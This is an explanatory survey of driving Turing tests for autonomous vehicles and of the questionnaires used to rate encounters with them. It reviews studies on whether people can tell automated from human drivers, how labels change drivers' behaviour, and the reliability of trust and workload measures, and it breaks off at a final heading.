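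Someone judging whether a car is driven by a human or an AV can be in one of three positions. An observer watches from outside, usually on video. A passenger rides in the car without seeing the driver. An interacting driver shares the road with the car and can speed up, close a gap or hang back to see how it responds. Only the interacting driver can test the car in this way, much like the judge in Turing's test, who could ask any question.

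### Hits, false alarms and guessing

Suppose a participant watches 20 clips, 10 of an AV and 10 of a human driver, and answers "AV" to 8 of the AV clips and 6 of the human ones. Her *hit rate* is 80%, but her *false-alarm rate* is 60%. Much of her success on the AV clips therefore comes from answering "AV" often. She is right about 8 AV clips and 4 human ones, or 12 out of 20. The *chance level*, the average score from guessing, is 10.

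Someone who can't tell an AV from a human driver will have roughly equal hit and false-alarm rates, however often she answers "AV". The two rates are therefore safer to interpret than a single accuracy figure, which also depends on the mix of clips. With 15 AV clips and 5 human ones, a participant who answered "AV" every time would be right 75% of the time.

If judges score near chance at telling an AV from a human driver, the AV may drive like a person, or the judges may have seen too little of its driving to notice a difference.

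### Five seconds from behind

*Turing in the Driver's Seat* (Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) reports an online test in which 769 people watched clips of a Tesla changing lanes on English motorways and dual carriageways. Tesla's Autopilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, made 30 of the lane changes, and a human driver made the other 30. Each clip lasted five seconds and was filmed by a camera following behind the car.

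| Who was driving | Answers of "Autopilot" | Answers of "human" | Share answering "Autopilot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 8,889 | 8,804 | 50.2% (hit rate) |
| Human driver | 8,241 | 8,391 | 49.5% (false-alarm rate) |

Stanton and colleagues conclude that lane changes by AVs and human drivers are virtually indistinguishable from behind. Their results support this, since participants' accuracy was very close to chance.

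The answers support little beyond this result, though, because Autopilot did so little in the clips. A human driver decided when to change lanes and moved the indicator stalk, and Autopilot then steered across. The researchers used only successful lane changes, so nobody saw Autopilot delay or abort one. The 34,325 answers also concern just 60 lane changes by one model of car. More viewers would have made the result for those 60 more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether it holds at junctions, during merging or in heavy traffic.

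Drivers who met automated cars in traffic were better at telling them from human-driven ones. Stange (2020) tested 51 drivers in four motorway scenarios with cars that drive themselves under some conditions and otherwise need a human driver. The participants identified the automated cars by their behaviour, but felt as safe around them as around human drivers.

### In the back seat, behind a curtain

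In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), 69 passengers judged whether a human or an AI was driving them around an island in Guangzhou, on real roads with traffic lights. They sat in the back, and a thick black drape hid the front seats. On each of three stages, between 0.6 and 1.6 kilometres long, the driver was either a person or WeRide ONE, a company's self-driving system. After each stage, passengers answered "AI driver", "not sure" or "human driver", which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

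Someone answering at random would average 0.5. Rides with the self-driving system averaged about 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.402), and rides with the human driver about 0.46 (0.381 to 0.548). Li and colleagues conclude that the system failed the test, because its average was clearly below 0.5.

The gap between the two kinds of ride is better evidence than a comparison with 0.5. A passenger who answered "AI driver" every time would also push the system's average below 0.5, and sitting behind a drape in a self-driving car must encourage that answer. The gap is about 0.14, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the gap is only a little over twice its standard error, and that treats all 201 rides as independent, although most passengers took three. So passengers probably could detect the system, but not very well, and they did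 not recognise the human driver as human.

A third of the passengers (23 of 69) worked for WeRide, and the rest were tourists and passers-by. The employees may have known how the company's cars brake, which would have made the test harder for the system to pass.

Comments about sharp or uneven braking and bumpy starts were most closely associated with judging the driver to be an AI, and comments about smoothness with judging it to be human. Yet passengers did not rate the two drivers significantly differently for safety or comfort, so to the extent that they could tell the two apart, they do not seem to have minded the AI.

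### The "machine-like" style that learned from people

Peng, Merat and colleagues in Leeds compared driving styles from the passenger's position in a simulator with a moving base. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, 24 people rode along the same five miles of country and village roads in three styles. Two were recordings of real people driving, one gentle and one fast. The third, which the researchers call machine-like, was the only one with a learned controller, a neural network trained on the driving of ten people.

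Peng and colleagues conclude that participants could distinguish human-like from machine-like controllers, but they never asked participants whether a human or a machine was driving. Participants rated how comfortable and how natural each drive felt, and the researchers had defined a natural style as the one "closest to your own driving". A cautious driver could therefore rate a fast style as very unnatural while being quite sure that a person was driving. These ratings can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

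The ratings are still useful for comparing styles. The odds of a high naturalness rating were about five times as great for the gentle recording as for the learned controller, and 2.6 times as great for the fast recording as for the learned controller. The gentle recording was also rated clearly more comfortable than the other two, but the fast recording was not rated significantly more comfortable than the learned controller over the whole drive (p = 0.49). Thrill-seeking participants found the fast style about as natural as the gentle one, but less comfortable.

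The learned controller was also fairly crude. Peng and colleagues list as limitations the small number of drivers it learned from and the simple, hand-calibrated controllers that turned its output into movement. Its speed fluctuated more than the gentle driver's. A better-trained policy might have performed much better.

### A table with too many human drives

Judges who can interact with a car should have the best chance of telling whether a person or a machine is driving it. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* by Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), 30 people drove in a simulator on a motorway they shared with a pink car. In half the drives, a *confederate* (a person working with the experimenters) drove the pink car from a linked simulator in another room, and in the rest a computer model called i4Driving drove it.

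This model is a set of written rules for changing lanes and keeping a distance, not a learned controller. Its designers added perception errors and a response to pressure from other drivers to make it more humanlike. They built it as a simulated driver, to provide realistic traffic for other people to test AVs in.

Each participant drove three situations with both the model and the confederate. In these, the pink car joined from a ramp, overtook a truck, or had to swap lanes with the participant before the motorway split. The car appeared three times in each drive, so participants could try different ways of dealing with it, and they described aloud what they noticed. After each drive they rated the car from 1 to 7 on several scales, including how realistic its behaviour was "compared to a human driver".

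Participants rated the model as significantly less realistic and less predictable than the confederate (p < 0.001 for both). Yet Tang and colleagues also write that participants "could not reliably distinguish" the two, with an accuracy of only 67.3%. This claim is hard to reconcile with the difference in realism, because both rest on the same ratings. The researchers calculated the accuracy by counting realism ratings of 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and dropping every 4.

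The published table of verdicts contains a mistake. Its columns are supposed to show who was really driving, and they add up to 48 drives by the model and 108 by the confederate. But 30 participants each drove three situations with the confederate, which makes only 90 drives. The labels on the rows and columns must be the wrong way round. If the rows show who was driving, the numbers fit:

| Who drove the pink car | Rated 1–3 ("model") | Rated 5–7 ("human") | Total |
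|---|---|---|---|
| i4Driving model | 37 | 40 | 77 |
| Confederate | 11 | 68 | 79 |

Both totals are now below 90, and the 24 missing drives are the ones that participants rated 4. The published precision and recall point to the same mistake. *Precision* is the share of "human" verdicts that were right, and *recall* is the share of human drives that received the verdict "human". In the corrected table, precision is 68/108 = 0.630 and recall is 68/79 = 0.861. The paper reports 0.861 as precision and 0.630 as recall, as would happen if the table's rows and columns had been swapped.

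Participants judged the confederate's driving unrealistic in only 11 of 79 drives, although Tang and colleagues write that they did so frequently. The 40 drives cited for that claim were those in which the model passed for human, a little over half of its total. Participants therefore had a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 14% for spotting the model, compared with 50.2% and 49.5% in the Tesla test.

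### Is 67.3% any better than guessing?

Participants answered correctly in 105 of 156 drives (37 + 68). Guessing would give 78 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(156 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.2. The actual score is 27 higher, which is more than four standard deviations.

This calculation treats the 156 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to six of them. An observant participant could be right six times for the same reason, so the ratings carry less information than ratings from 156 different people would. Even if they were equivalent to only 78 independent ratings, 67.3% would still be about three standard deviations above chance.

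People could tell the model from a person, but about one in three of their verdicts was wrong. "Could not reliably distinguish" is therefore a fair description only of a single verdict.

Participants' true ability to tell the model from the human confederate may be higher or lower than 67.3%, because nobody asked them to tell the two apart. The experimenters said that computers drove all the cars, and revealed the confederate only at the end. A participant who believed this was judging how good each program was. She might have given the model a 5 because it imitated a human decently, and the researchers would have counted that as mistaking it for a person.

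Some of what participants noticed resulted from faults in the experiment. When they refused to let the pink car in from the ramp, the model sometimes drove along the hard shoulder or disappeared. Half of the participants (15 of 30) remarked on this, and a disappearing car is easy to tell from one driven by a human. In the overtaking situation, 26 of the 30 commented on strong acceleration and speeding, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the need to reach the truck in time. Eight complained that the model ignored their indicators, but the software never passed it the indicator signals.

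Other complaints were about the model itself. Sixteen people said it cut in on them sharply, and nine said it drove beside them for too long. These comments are probably more useful to its designers than the accuracy figure, because they describe behavior the designers can fix.

### Should an AV drive like a person?

Simulated drivers should behave like human drivers, including their faults, because traffic in which nobody speeds, hesitates or misjudges a gap would be too easy a test for an AV.

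The case is less clear for the AV itself. People predict what other drivers will do from their experience of human driving, so an AV that brakes where no person would can surprise them. Stanton and colleagues cite reports that in most collisions involving self-driving cars, a human driver hits the self-driving car from behind. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Michigan, argues similarly for AVs that interpret the road as people do. It raises the question of when an AV would seem too timid at a junction, for example if it waited for a ten-second gap. The answer depends on location, since Mcity also notes that drivers' expectations vary between cities and countries.

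On the other hand, people drive badly in familiar ways. The non-yielding AV in New York was both familiar and stressful. A policy could pass a driving Turing test by copying undesirable human behavior such as tailgating and cutting in.

People do not always prefer human habits in an automated car. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which passengers judged a car that held the exact centre of its lane to be more competent than one that drifted a little. In another study they cite, older people preferred the faster driving of younger people to a replay of their own. Passengers also trusted an automated pod equally whether it crossed a junction boldly or after a cautious, human-like peek.

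A car that drives unusually can also be easy to deal with. Drivers cope well with trams and milk floats, which behave differently from other traffic but consistently. Human-likeness is probably most useful when an AV meets people who have never seen one, and less so once they have learned how it drives. A team that wants to know whether other drivers can predict an AV can ask them directly, as Tang and colleagues did on a separate scale, without asking whether it seems human.

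### A sensor on the roof

In *Effects of marking automated vehicles on human drivers on highways*, Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020) expect the first AVs to drive as cautiously as learners, whose cars carry a sign in many countries. Driving-school cars in Germany tend to have markings, so they tested marked AVs in a simulation study with 40 participants. A sign might make other drivers more patient, but it might also tempt them to push in.

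The GATEway project in Greenwich, London, separated the effect of recognising an AV from the effect of its driving. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes the simulator trial, in which 60 people encountered cars that all behaved identically. Some cars had a roof sensor, and an information sheet explained that these were AVs, which avoid risks and obey traffic laws. Any difference in how people treated the two kinds of car therefore had to come from what they believed about them. The trial did not test a controller, learned or otherwise.

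At a junction, participants crossed a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 miles per hour, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. They accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars were AVs and 4.42 seconds when 80% were (p = 0.04), a difference of less than two metres at that speed.

The other results don't fit very well with the explanation that people took more risks because they trusted AVs to stop. Drivers pulled into gaps of about the same size in front of AVs and human-driven cars, and a more conspicuous sensor made no significant difference to the gaps. People also pulled out in front of AVs roughly in proportion to their share of the traffic. AVs were 18% of the cars that people pulled out in front of when they made up 20% of the traffic, and 82% when they made up 80%. TRL tested many effects, so one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence.

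The same participants also had to overtake a slow car while two faster ones approached in the outside lane. They usually let both go by. They pulled into the gap between the two in 9 of 120 drives (7.5%) when the rear car was human-driven and in 36 of 240 (15%) when it was an AV. TRL considered these numbers too small for a proper test. Four participants made 19 of the 45 moves, but the difference remains without them. The other 56 pulled in on 4 of 112 drives in front of a human-driven car and 22 of 224 in front of an AV. This is a stronger hint of a real effect than the gaps at the junction, although some participants said they recognised the AV only after it had passed, too late to affect their decision.

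One of the four pulled out in front of every AV, explaining that AVs "dropped back when you pull out". He never pulled out in front of a human-driven car, so he didn't find out that those would have dropped back too. Most participants said the type of car made no difference to them, and one compared the question to asking whether he would treat a car differently because a woman was driving it.

### What drivers expect of the car

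Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), a team in Delft, varied both how the AVs drove and whether people could recognise them. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers' …* reports that drivers accepted larger gaps at T-junctions when the AVs were both recognisable and aggressive. The team's slides, *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections in Mixed Human Driven and Automated Vehicle Traffic* (2022), report a similar effect on the *critical gap*, an estimate of the smallest gap a driver will accept. When drivers pulled out in front of recognisable AVs, their critical gap was larger among aggressive AVs than among defensive ones. The dataset that Reddy, Farah and Hoogendoorn published in 2025 covers 95 participants, three-quarters of them men.

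In Greenwich, where people had read that AVs avoid risks, gaps were slightly smaller when there were more AVs around. In Delft, people left more room for recognisable AVs that drove aggressively. Both results make sense if the effect of a label depends on what drivers already expect of the car. Labelling a well-behaved AV might then help it among drivers who know how it behaves, or lead them to take advantage of it, while a labelled aggressive AV would get more space.

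Such reactions can also affect traffic forecasts, most of which assume that people will drive around AVs as they do now. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency of Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates gap-acceptance models from four simulator scenarios and puts them into SUMO, the program that supplied the traffic in Milan.

### Following a car that looks automated

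*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) describes a later Delft experiment in which 47 people followed another car along a single-lane road. The car looked like either an AV or an ordinary car. Earlier on the route, participants had driven among cars with either an AV-like or a human-like driving style. The AV-like cars kept strictly to the speed limit and held constant time gaps. Each participant drove all four combinations of appearance and style.

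The researchers then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each drive. In that formula, a driver aims for a safe gap g, which itself depends on several quantities:

g = s₀ + T · v + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is the distance the driver leaves at a standstill, T is the time gap the driver keeps when moving, v is the driver's speed and Δv is how fast the driver is closing on the car ahead, while a is the strongest acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. Someone driving at 10 metres per second behind a car at the same speed, with s₀ = 3 metres and T = 1.5 seconds, would aim for a gap of 3 + 15 = 18 metres.

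When the car ahead looked like an AV, the estimate of s₀ fell by 1.3 metres in the standard formula and 1.6 metres in a variant (p = 0.05 and 0.03, respectively), so drivers were apparently willing to stop closer to it. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust and link it to a study of real crashes, which typically involved a human driver running into an AV that had stopped.

The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract also mentions shorter time gaps behind AVs, but the AV's appearance had no significant effect on the time-gap term, T, in either formula (p = 0.79 and 0.66). In simple comparisons, none of the typical values differed robustly between the four conditions. The fitted formulas were off by roughly 14 metres in following distance, about a quarter of the average, so a 1.5-metre shift in one of their terms needs confirmation. The AV's appearance seemed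 to lower drivers' desired speed by 6 km/h in one formula and by less than 2 km/h in the other, and the researchers warn that this term partly absorbs errors in the model.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2020 field test by Zhao and others in which people followed a real car. When the car was recognisable as an AV, drivers who believed in the technology followed more closely than usual and sceptics stayed further back. Neither group changed when the car was not recognisable as an AV. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the opposite changes might cancel out, so that recognising the AV appeared to have no effect.

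AVs can change how people drive even when nobody recognises them. Reddy and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which unmarked AVs followed other cars closely. The drivers' median time gap was 2.09 seconds with no AVs in the traffic, 1.70 seconds when half the cars were AVs and 1.35 seconds when all were. In another experiment, unmarked AVs kept long gaps, and people's average gap grew from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main stretch of motorway but shrank around the on-ramps, possibly because of congestion. People may copy the traffic around them, or denser or steadier traffic may leave them less choice.

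### What a hidden AV leaves out

Hiding an AV's identity keeps opinions about machines out of the ratings, provided that nothing reveals which car is the AV, as the paint did in the Delft merging study. Tang and colleagues hid it by telling participants that computers drove every car. A participant who dislikes computer drivers would then rate the human confederate lower too, so the difference between the AV's and the confederate's ratings would still reflect the driving.

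People will recognise many AVs on real roads by their sensors or branding. A study that doesn't tell participants which car is the AV can measure how they respond to its driving, but not whether they would exploit a car they knew was an AV. Stanton and colleagues mention a Waymo car that got stuck on a slip road because other drivers would not let it in, and Volvo's decision to leave its prototypes unmarked so that nobody would bully them. They still recommend that AVs display their status on all sides so that other drivers know what to expect, though they admit this could invite bullying. Stange sensibly adds that the label should show whether the car is driving itself at that moment. A permanent badge would mislead other drivers whenever a person took over.

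Hiding the AV also stops drivers from using what they have learned about AVs. Someone who has met a hesitant AV three times may know how to deal with a fourth, but only if she can see that it is the same kind of car. A study with hidden AVs may therefore overestimate how hard they are to drive alongside.

A team can avoid choosing between the two by varying the label and the driving separately, as Reddy and colleagues did in 2026. Suppose participants give these average ratings for perceived safety, on a scale from 1 to 5:

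| | Looks like an ordinary car | Looks like an AV |
|---|---|---|
| Person driving | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Learned policy driving | 3.5 | 3.1 |

In this invented example, visibly labeling the car as an AV lowers its rating by 0.4 whether a human or the policy is driving, and the policy's driving lowers it by 0.5 with or without the label. A team that compared only an unlabeled human-driven car with a labeled AV would find a drop of 0.9 and might try to fix all of it by changing the policy, although the label causes 0.4 of the drop.

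## What questionnaires about driving experience measure

A rating of 3.1 for perceived safety may reflect the car's driving, the label on the car or the wording of the question. Most studies that put people on the road with an AV rely on such ratings, and many of the researchers write their own questions. How to interpret an answer depends first on what the question is about.

| Subject of the question | Example | What the answer is evidence of |
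|---|---|---|
| The participant | "How many years have you held a licence?" | Who took part, as they describe themselves |
| One encounter | "How safe did you feel during that merge?" | How the encounter felt in this simulator |
| The AV as a driver | "How well did the other car drive?" | An opinion of the driving that the participant noticed |
| AVs in general | "Would you like to see more AVs on the road?" | An attitude, which the participant may have held for years |

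Researchers go wrong when they use an answer about one subject as evidence about another. When participants felt no difference between two kinds of traffic, the Milan team took this as a sign that drivers accept AVs. Participants' answers about themselves also need care. Most people know how long they have had a licence, but Abdelrahman sorted his results by an opinion, "I'm good at driving games".

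Attitudes to AVs can also affect how people rate a single encounter. In *A Simulator Study on Car User's Perceptions in Interaction with Autonomous Shuttles*, Meda, Ilic and colleagues analysed the answers of 22 people who drove twice across a simulated Munich campus alongside a shuttle bus. The shuttle behaved identically both times, but before the second drive the experimenters told participants that it was autonomous. Average perceived safety fell from 5.9 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale.

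That is a very large drop for one spoken sentence, and it may be partly a mistake. The paper gives the same mean and standard deviation (2.818 and 1.816) for safety with the autonomous shuttle as for stress with it, so someone may have copied the wrong figures. Stress hardly differed between the two drives, which would be strange if people felt so much less safe. Everyone also drove with the "autonomous" shuttle second, so the order could have affected the ratings.

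### NASA-TLX and workload

A standard questionnaire at least lets researchers compare their results with those of other studies. The best known for workload is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). NASA developed it in the 1980s over three years and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, used it.

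On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants rate six aspects of a task on lines with 20 equal intervals. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), part of an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gives the full wording. The table shortens that wording and adds invented answers from a driver who has just dealt with a merging AV. Each interval counts as 5 points.

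| Aspect | Question | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and looking did it take? | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, turning and controlling did it take? | 20 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried was the pace? | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 50 | 3 |
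| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | 40 | 2 |

The weights come from 15 quick choices. The participant sees every possible pair of aspects and picks the one that matters more to workload, and an aspect's weight is the number of times the participant picks it. The overall score is the weighted average:

(70×5 + 20×0 + 60×4 + 30×1 + 50×3 + 40×2) / 15 ≈ 57

Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, called the raw TLX, which is 270 / 6 = 45 here. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed the questionnaire, which she helped to create. In the 29 that compared raw and weighted scores, the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". A paper should state which score it used, because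 the same answers give a raw score of 45 and a weighted score of 57 in this example.

A single total can also hide what was wrong, and *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning about this. If the invented driver had rated mental demand 40 and frustration 70, the raw score would still be 45, but the developer's problem would be that the AV was irritating to deal with rather than hard to work out.

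The questions also cover the driver's whole task. If a two-minute drive includes a ten-second merge, much of the score reflects the effort of steering an unfamiliar simulator. Researchers have not agreed on a score at which workload becomes too high. Hart thought the field was a long way from finding one, partly because people rate a task against whatever they have just done. A score of 45 with an AV therefore means little unless the same people have rated the same drive with a human partner.

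### Trust, acceptance and driving habits

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) lists its twelve statements, which participants rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the unfavourable answers by subtracting them from 8, then average all twelve.

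That single score now looks like a mistake. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers scored trust and distrust separately. Separate scores make sense for driving because someone may find an AV dependable at red lights and still be wary of it on a slip road, and an average would describe neither feeling. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found that the original questionnaire tends to produce favourable ratings.

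A driver in another car may not mean the same thing by trust as a passenger in an AV. Scharowski and colleagues use a common definition, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. That fits a passenger whose car is taking them home. A driver in the next lane isn't relying on the AV to get them anywhere and mostly needs to believe that it won't hit them.

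Acceptance questionnaires have a similar problem. *Drive Right* (Qiao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) based its questionnaire on established models of why people adopt new technology. The 36 participants, mostly students, rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), three each on trust, perceived risk, usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. One intention statement is "I expect to purchase an autonomous vehicle in the future". Only one of the fifteen is directly about sharing the road: "I am worried about the interaction of an autonomous vehicle with conventional vehicles". The intention ratings don't measure how people feel about sharing the road, because someone who looks forward to owning an AV could still hate driving beside one.

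Researchers can use the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire to describe their sample. Drivers report how often they misjudge the speed of an oncoming car, for example, or deliberately break the speed limit, and researchers score mistakes separately from deliberate violations. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar et al., 2025) used a shortened version with 206 people online. In a study with ten participants, it would be useful to know that seven admit to tailgating, although the answers show only what people admit to.

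### Questionnaires made for somebody else

None of these questionnaires was designed for people who encounter an AV while driving another car, and Scarì and colleagues found no standard questionnaire for such encounters. They suggest borrowing questionnaires from research on robots. One candidate is the Perceived Social Intelligence Scale, which covers 20 aspects of a robot's social behaviour. Typical questions in such questionnaires are whether the robot is friendly and whether it behaves appropriately.

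Researchers who borrow a questionnaire usually reword it. Tanevska and colleagues took a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots and replaced "operating a robot in front of other people" with driving an autonomous car while others watch. Their participants imagined themselves inside the car. In *Bumpy Ride* (2025), people riding in a moving vehicle answered part of a newer trust questionnaire and rated their safety on scales from −3 to +3. These are sensible choices for passengers, but questions that work well for passengers may not work for a driver in the next lane.

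Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the publications using the trust questionnaire from 2000 change its wording, and note that researchers rarely retest it afterwards. Of the questionnaires described here, NASA-TLX probably needs the least adapting, because people rate their own task, not the machine. Hart found that 8% of the studies she reviewed concerned car drivers.

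### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent the answers are, so the same person in the same circumstances should give roughly the same score. *Validity* is whether the score measures what the researchers say it does. A speedometer that always shows 10 km/h too much is reliable but not valid.

To check reliability, researchers can ask the same people again later or ask several questions about the same thing and see whether the answers go together. If the answers to k questions correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their combined score is roughly

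k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With three questions and r = 0.5, the reliability is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, on a scale where 1 means no random error. If there is only one question, r can't be calculated because there is no second answer to correlate with the first.

To check validity, researchers need to compare the score with something else. They might program one AV to cut in sharply and another to leave plenty of room, then see whether people rate the first as less safe. They might also compare the score with an established questionnaire or with what people did.

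If participants answer a home-made question only once, at the end, about one AV, researchers can't check whether the scores would differ for another AV or stay the same on another day. Suppose eleven people rate the AV's driving at 4.2 out of 5 on average. They might have given the same score to any AV that stayed on the track, or given 3.6 if the researcher had asked the next morning.

Scarì and colleagues asked participants how well they could understand "the other participant's intentions", and the average answer was 3.5 out of 5. Each participant had merged with both a human partner and AVs, but believed that the partner drove all the cars. They gave one answer for all of them, so the average can't show whether the AVs were harder to understand. The separate questions about the cars' colours were much more informative.

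Even a well-known questionnaire isn't guaranteed to have been tested for reliability and validity. According to the HRI Scale Database, the paper that introduced the trust questionnaire reported neither, and the original NASA-TLX document reported a test of validity but not of reliability. Other researchers later reported some of the missing tests.

A single question can still be useful if participants answer it often. When they rate safety after every merge, researchers can see whether they rate similar merges similarly and whether the ratings change with the car. Long questionnaires are less suited to this, since someone who has to answer twelve questions after each of forty merges will soon stop reading them.

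### "Was the AV better than human drivers?"

Developers want to know this, and Abdelrahman asked his eleven participants a very similar question. But people can interpret the question differently. One participant may compare the AV with herself, another with the average driver, and a third with a driver who cut in front of him that morning.

People tend to rate their own driving highly. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* summarises several studies of these self-ratings. Most participants in the United States and Sweden rated themselves as safer and more skilled than the others in their group, as did British drivers. In Finland and the Netherlands, candidates who failed their driving test had largely overestimated their skill. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)*, concludes that an AV safer than the average driver may not seem safe enough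 to most people, because they think they are better than average.

A participant who overrates her own driving may rate the AV too harshly if she compares it with herself, and too generously if she compares it with other drivers, whom she underrates. Experience seems to matter as well. In *Analysis of coping capacities and cognitive biases of novice drivers*, first-year drivers gave themselves an average of 6.91, while other drivers gave them between 5.35 and 6.24. Drivers with more than three years' experience rated themselves lower than others rated them. Researchers therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a standard amount from every rating.

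A result that participants have just seen can also affect their answers. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) examines two ways this may happen. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how things turned out, and a *contrast effect* is judging something by comparison with what one has just seen. In the paper's example, a computer system correctly diagnoses skin cancer in two patients, but a doctor spots it in only one. The system may gain more trust from the case that the doctor missed. Similarly, someone who has just crashed and then watched the AV finish may be impressed by driving that would otherwise seem ordinary. Abdelrahman's participants had just shared five laps with an AV that usually finished first.

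Participants may also want to please the experimenter. In a small study, the experimenter often built the AV, which can make participants reluctant to criticize it. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) lists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, among the biases of questionnaires. None of these driving studies measured how large the effect was.

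Participants may also guess what the researchers expect. When Meda and colleagues announced an autonomous shuttle and then asked about safety, participants could easily guess that the announcement was expected to affect their answers. Van Elburg and colleagues falsely warned participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant thought the car then drove more aggressively, and was surprised to learn that it was the same run as before.

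A better version avoids asking for a comparison at all. After every merge, and before any result appears on the screen, participants could rate these statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- I felt safe while the other car was merging.
- The other car left me enough room.
- I was worried that we would collide.
- I could tell what the other car was about to do.

Participants would also be able to choose "I did not notice the other car". The researchers would reverse-score the answer about colliding and check whether the first three answers correlate strongly enough to average. They should keep the last answer separate, because drivers in New York found the non-yielding AV easy to predict but still stressful.

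The participant doesn't know who is driving the other car, and half the time it is another person. The researchers subtract each participant's average rating for the human partner from their average rating for the AV, so participants don't have to imagine a typical human driver or think about their own skill. Someone other than the developer should hand out the questionnaire. The result only covers how one kind of merge felt with this AV and these partners, which is a narrower claim than "better than human drivers", but a reader will know what it means.

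### Twenty-four drivers and fifteen predictions

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested with 24 drivers in Delft whether people's ratings closely followed what happened on the road. If they did, researchers would need to collect only one of the two. The participants sat inside a partly automated car rather than alongside one, and the automation was a simple program that followed a recorded path, not a learned policy.

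Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and controlled only the steering, while the car stayed at 50 km/h. They overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. At some point in each of the eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him unless the driver intervened. In four drives, the driver and the automation steered together, both applying force to the wheel. In the other four, the automation stopped steering whenever the driver pushed hard enough.

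After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the recorded driving. As predicted, the more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car "understood my intentions" (p = 0.001). Contrary to another prediction, people reported significantly more control in drives where they had reacted later (p = 0.014). The data didn't clearly support any of the other 13 predictions.

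Fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false positive by chance about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 15 ≈ 0.003. The link with pushing against the wheel passes this stricter test, but the link with reaction time doesn't. The lack of a link in the other thirteen tests doesn't prove that ratings and behaviour are unrelated. George and colleagues point out that 24 people may have been too few to detect such links, and that averages over a whole drive can miss the few seconds a participant remembers.

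Even where the prediction succeeded, the rating is easy to misread. The car followed a fixed path whatever the driver wanted, so it did not understand anyone's intentions. Participants who said that it understood them were reporting that its pushes on the wheel happened to suit them. Their ratings are useful to someone designing a steering system, but they are poor evidence that the car could predict what drivers want.

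The link with reaction time, if it is real, is more worrying. George and colleagues suggest that people who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may make them feel more in control. A developer who looked only at the rating of control would prefer the drives in which people reacted almost too late.

Ratings and behaviour agreed better when the researchers compared the two ways of steering. When drivers shared the steering with the automation, they reacted faster, needed less force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also tended to report more control, safety and trust, although the researchers treat these rating differences as exploratory. Ratings may therefore be more useful for identifying the better of two systems than for identifying dangerous drives.

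People outside the AV can also behave differently from what they report. Most participants in Greenwich said the type of car made no difference to them, but as a group they pulled in ahead of AVs more often than ahead of human-driven cars.

### Ratings during the drive

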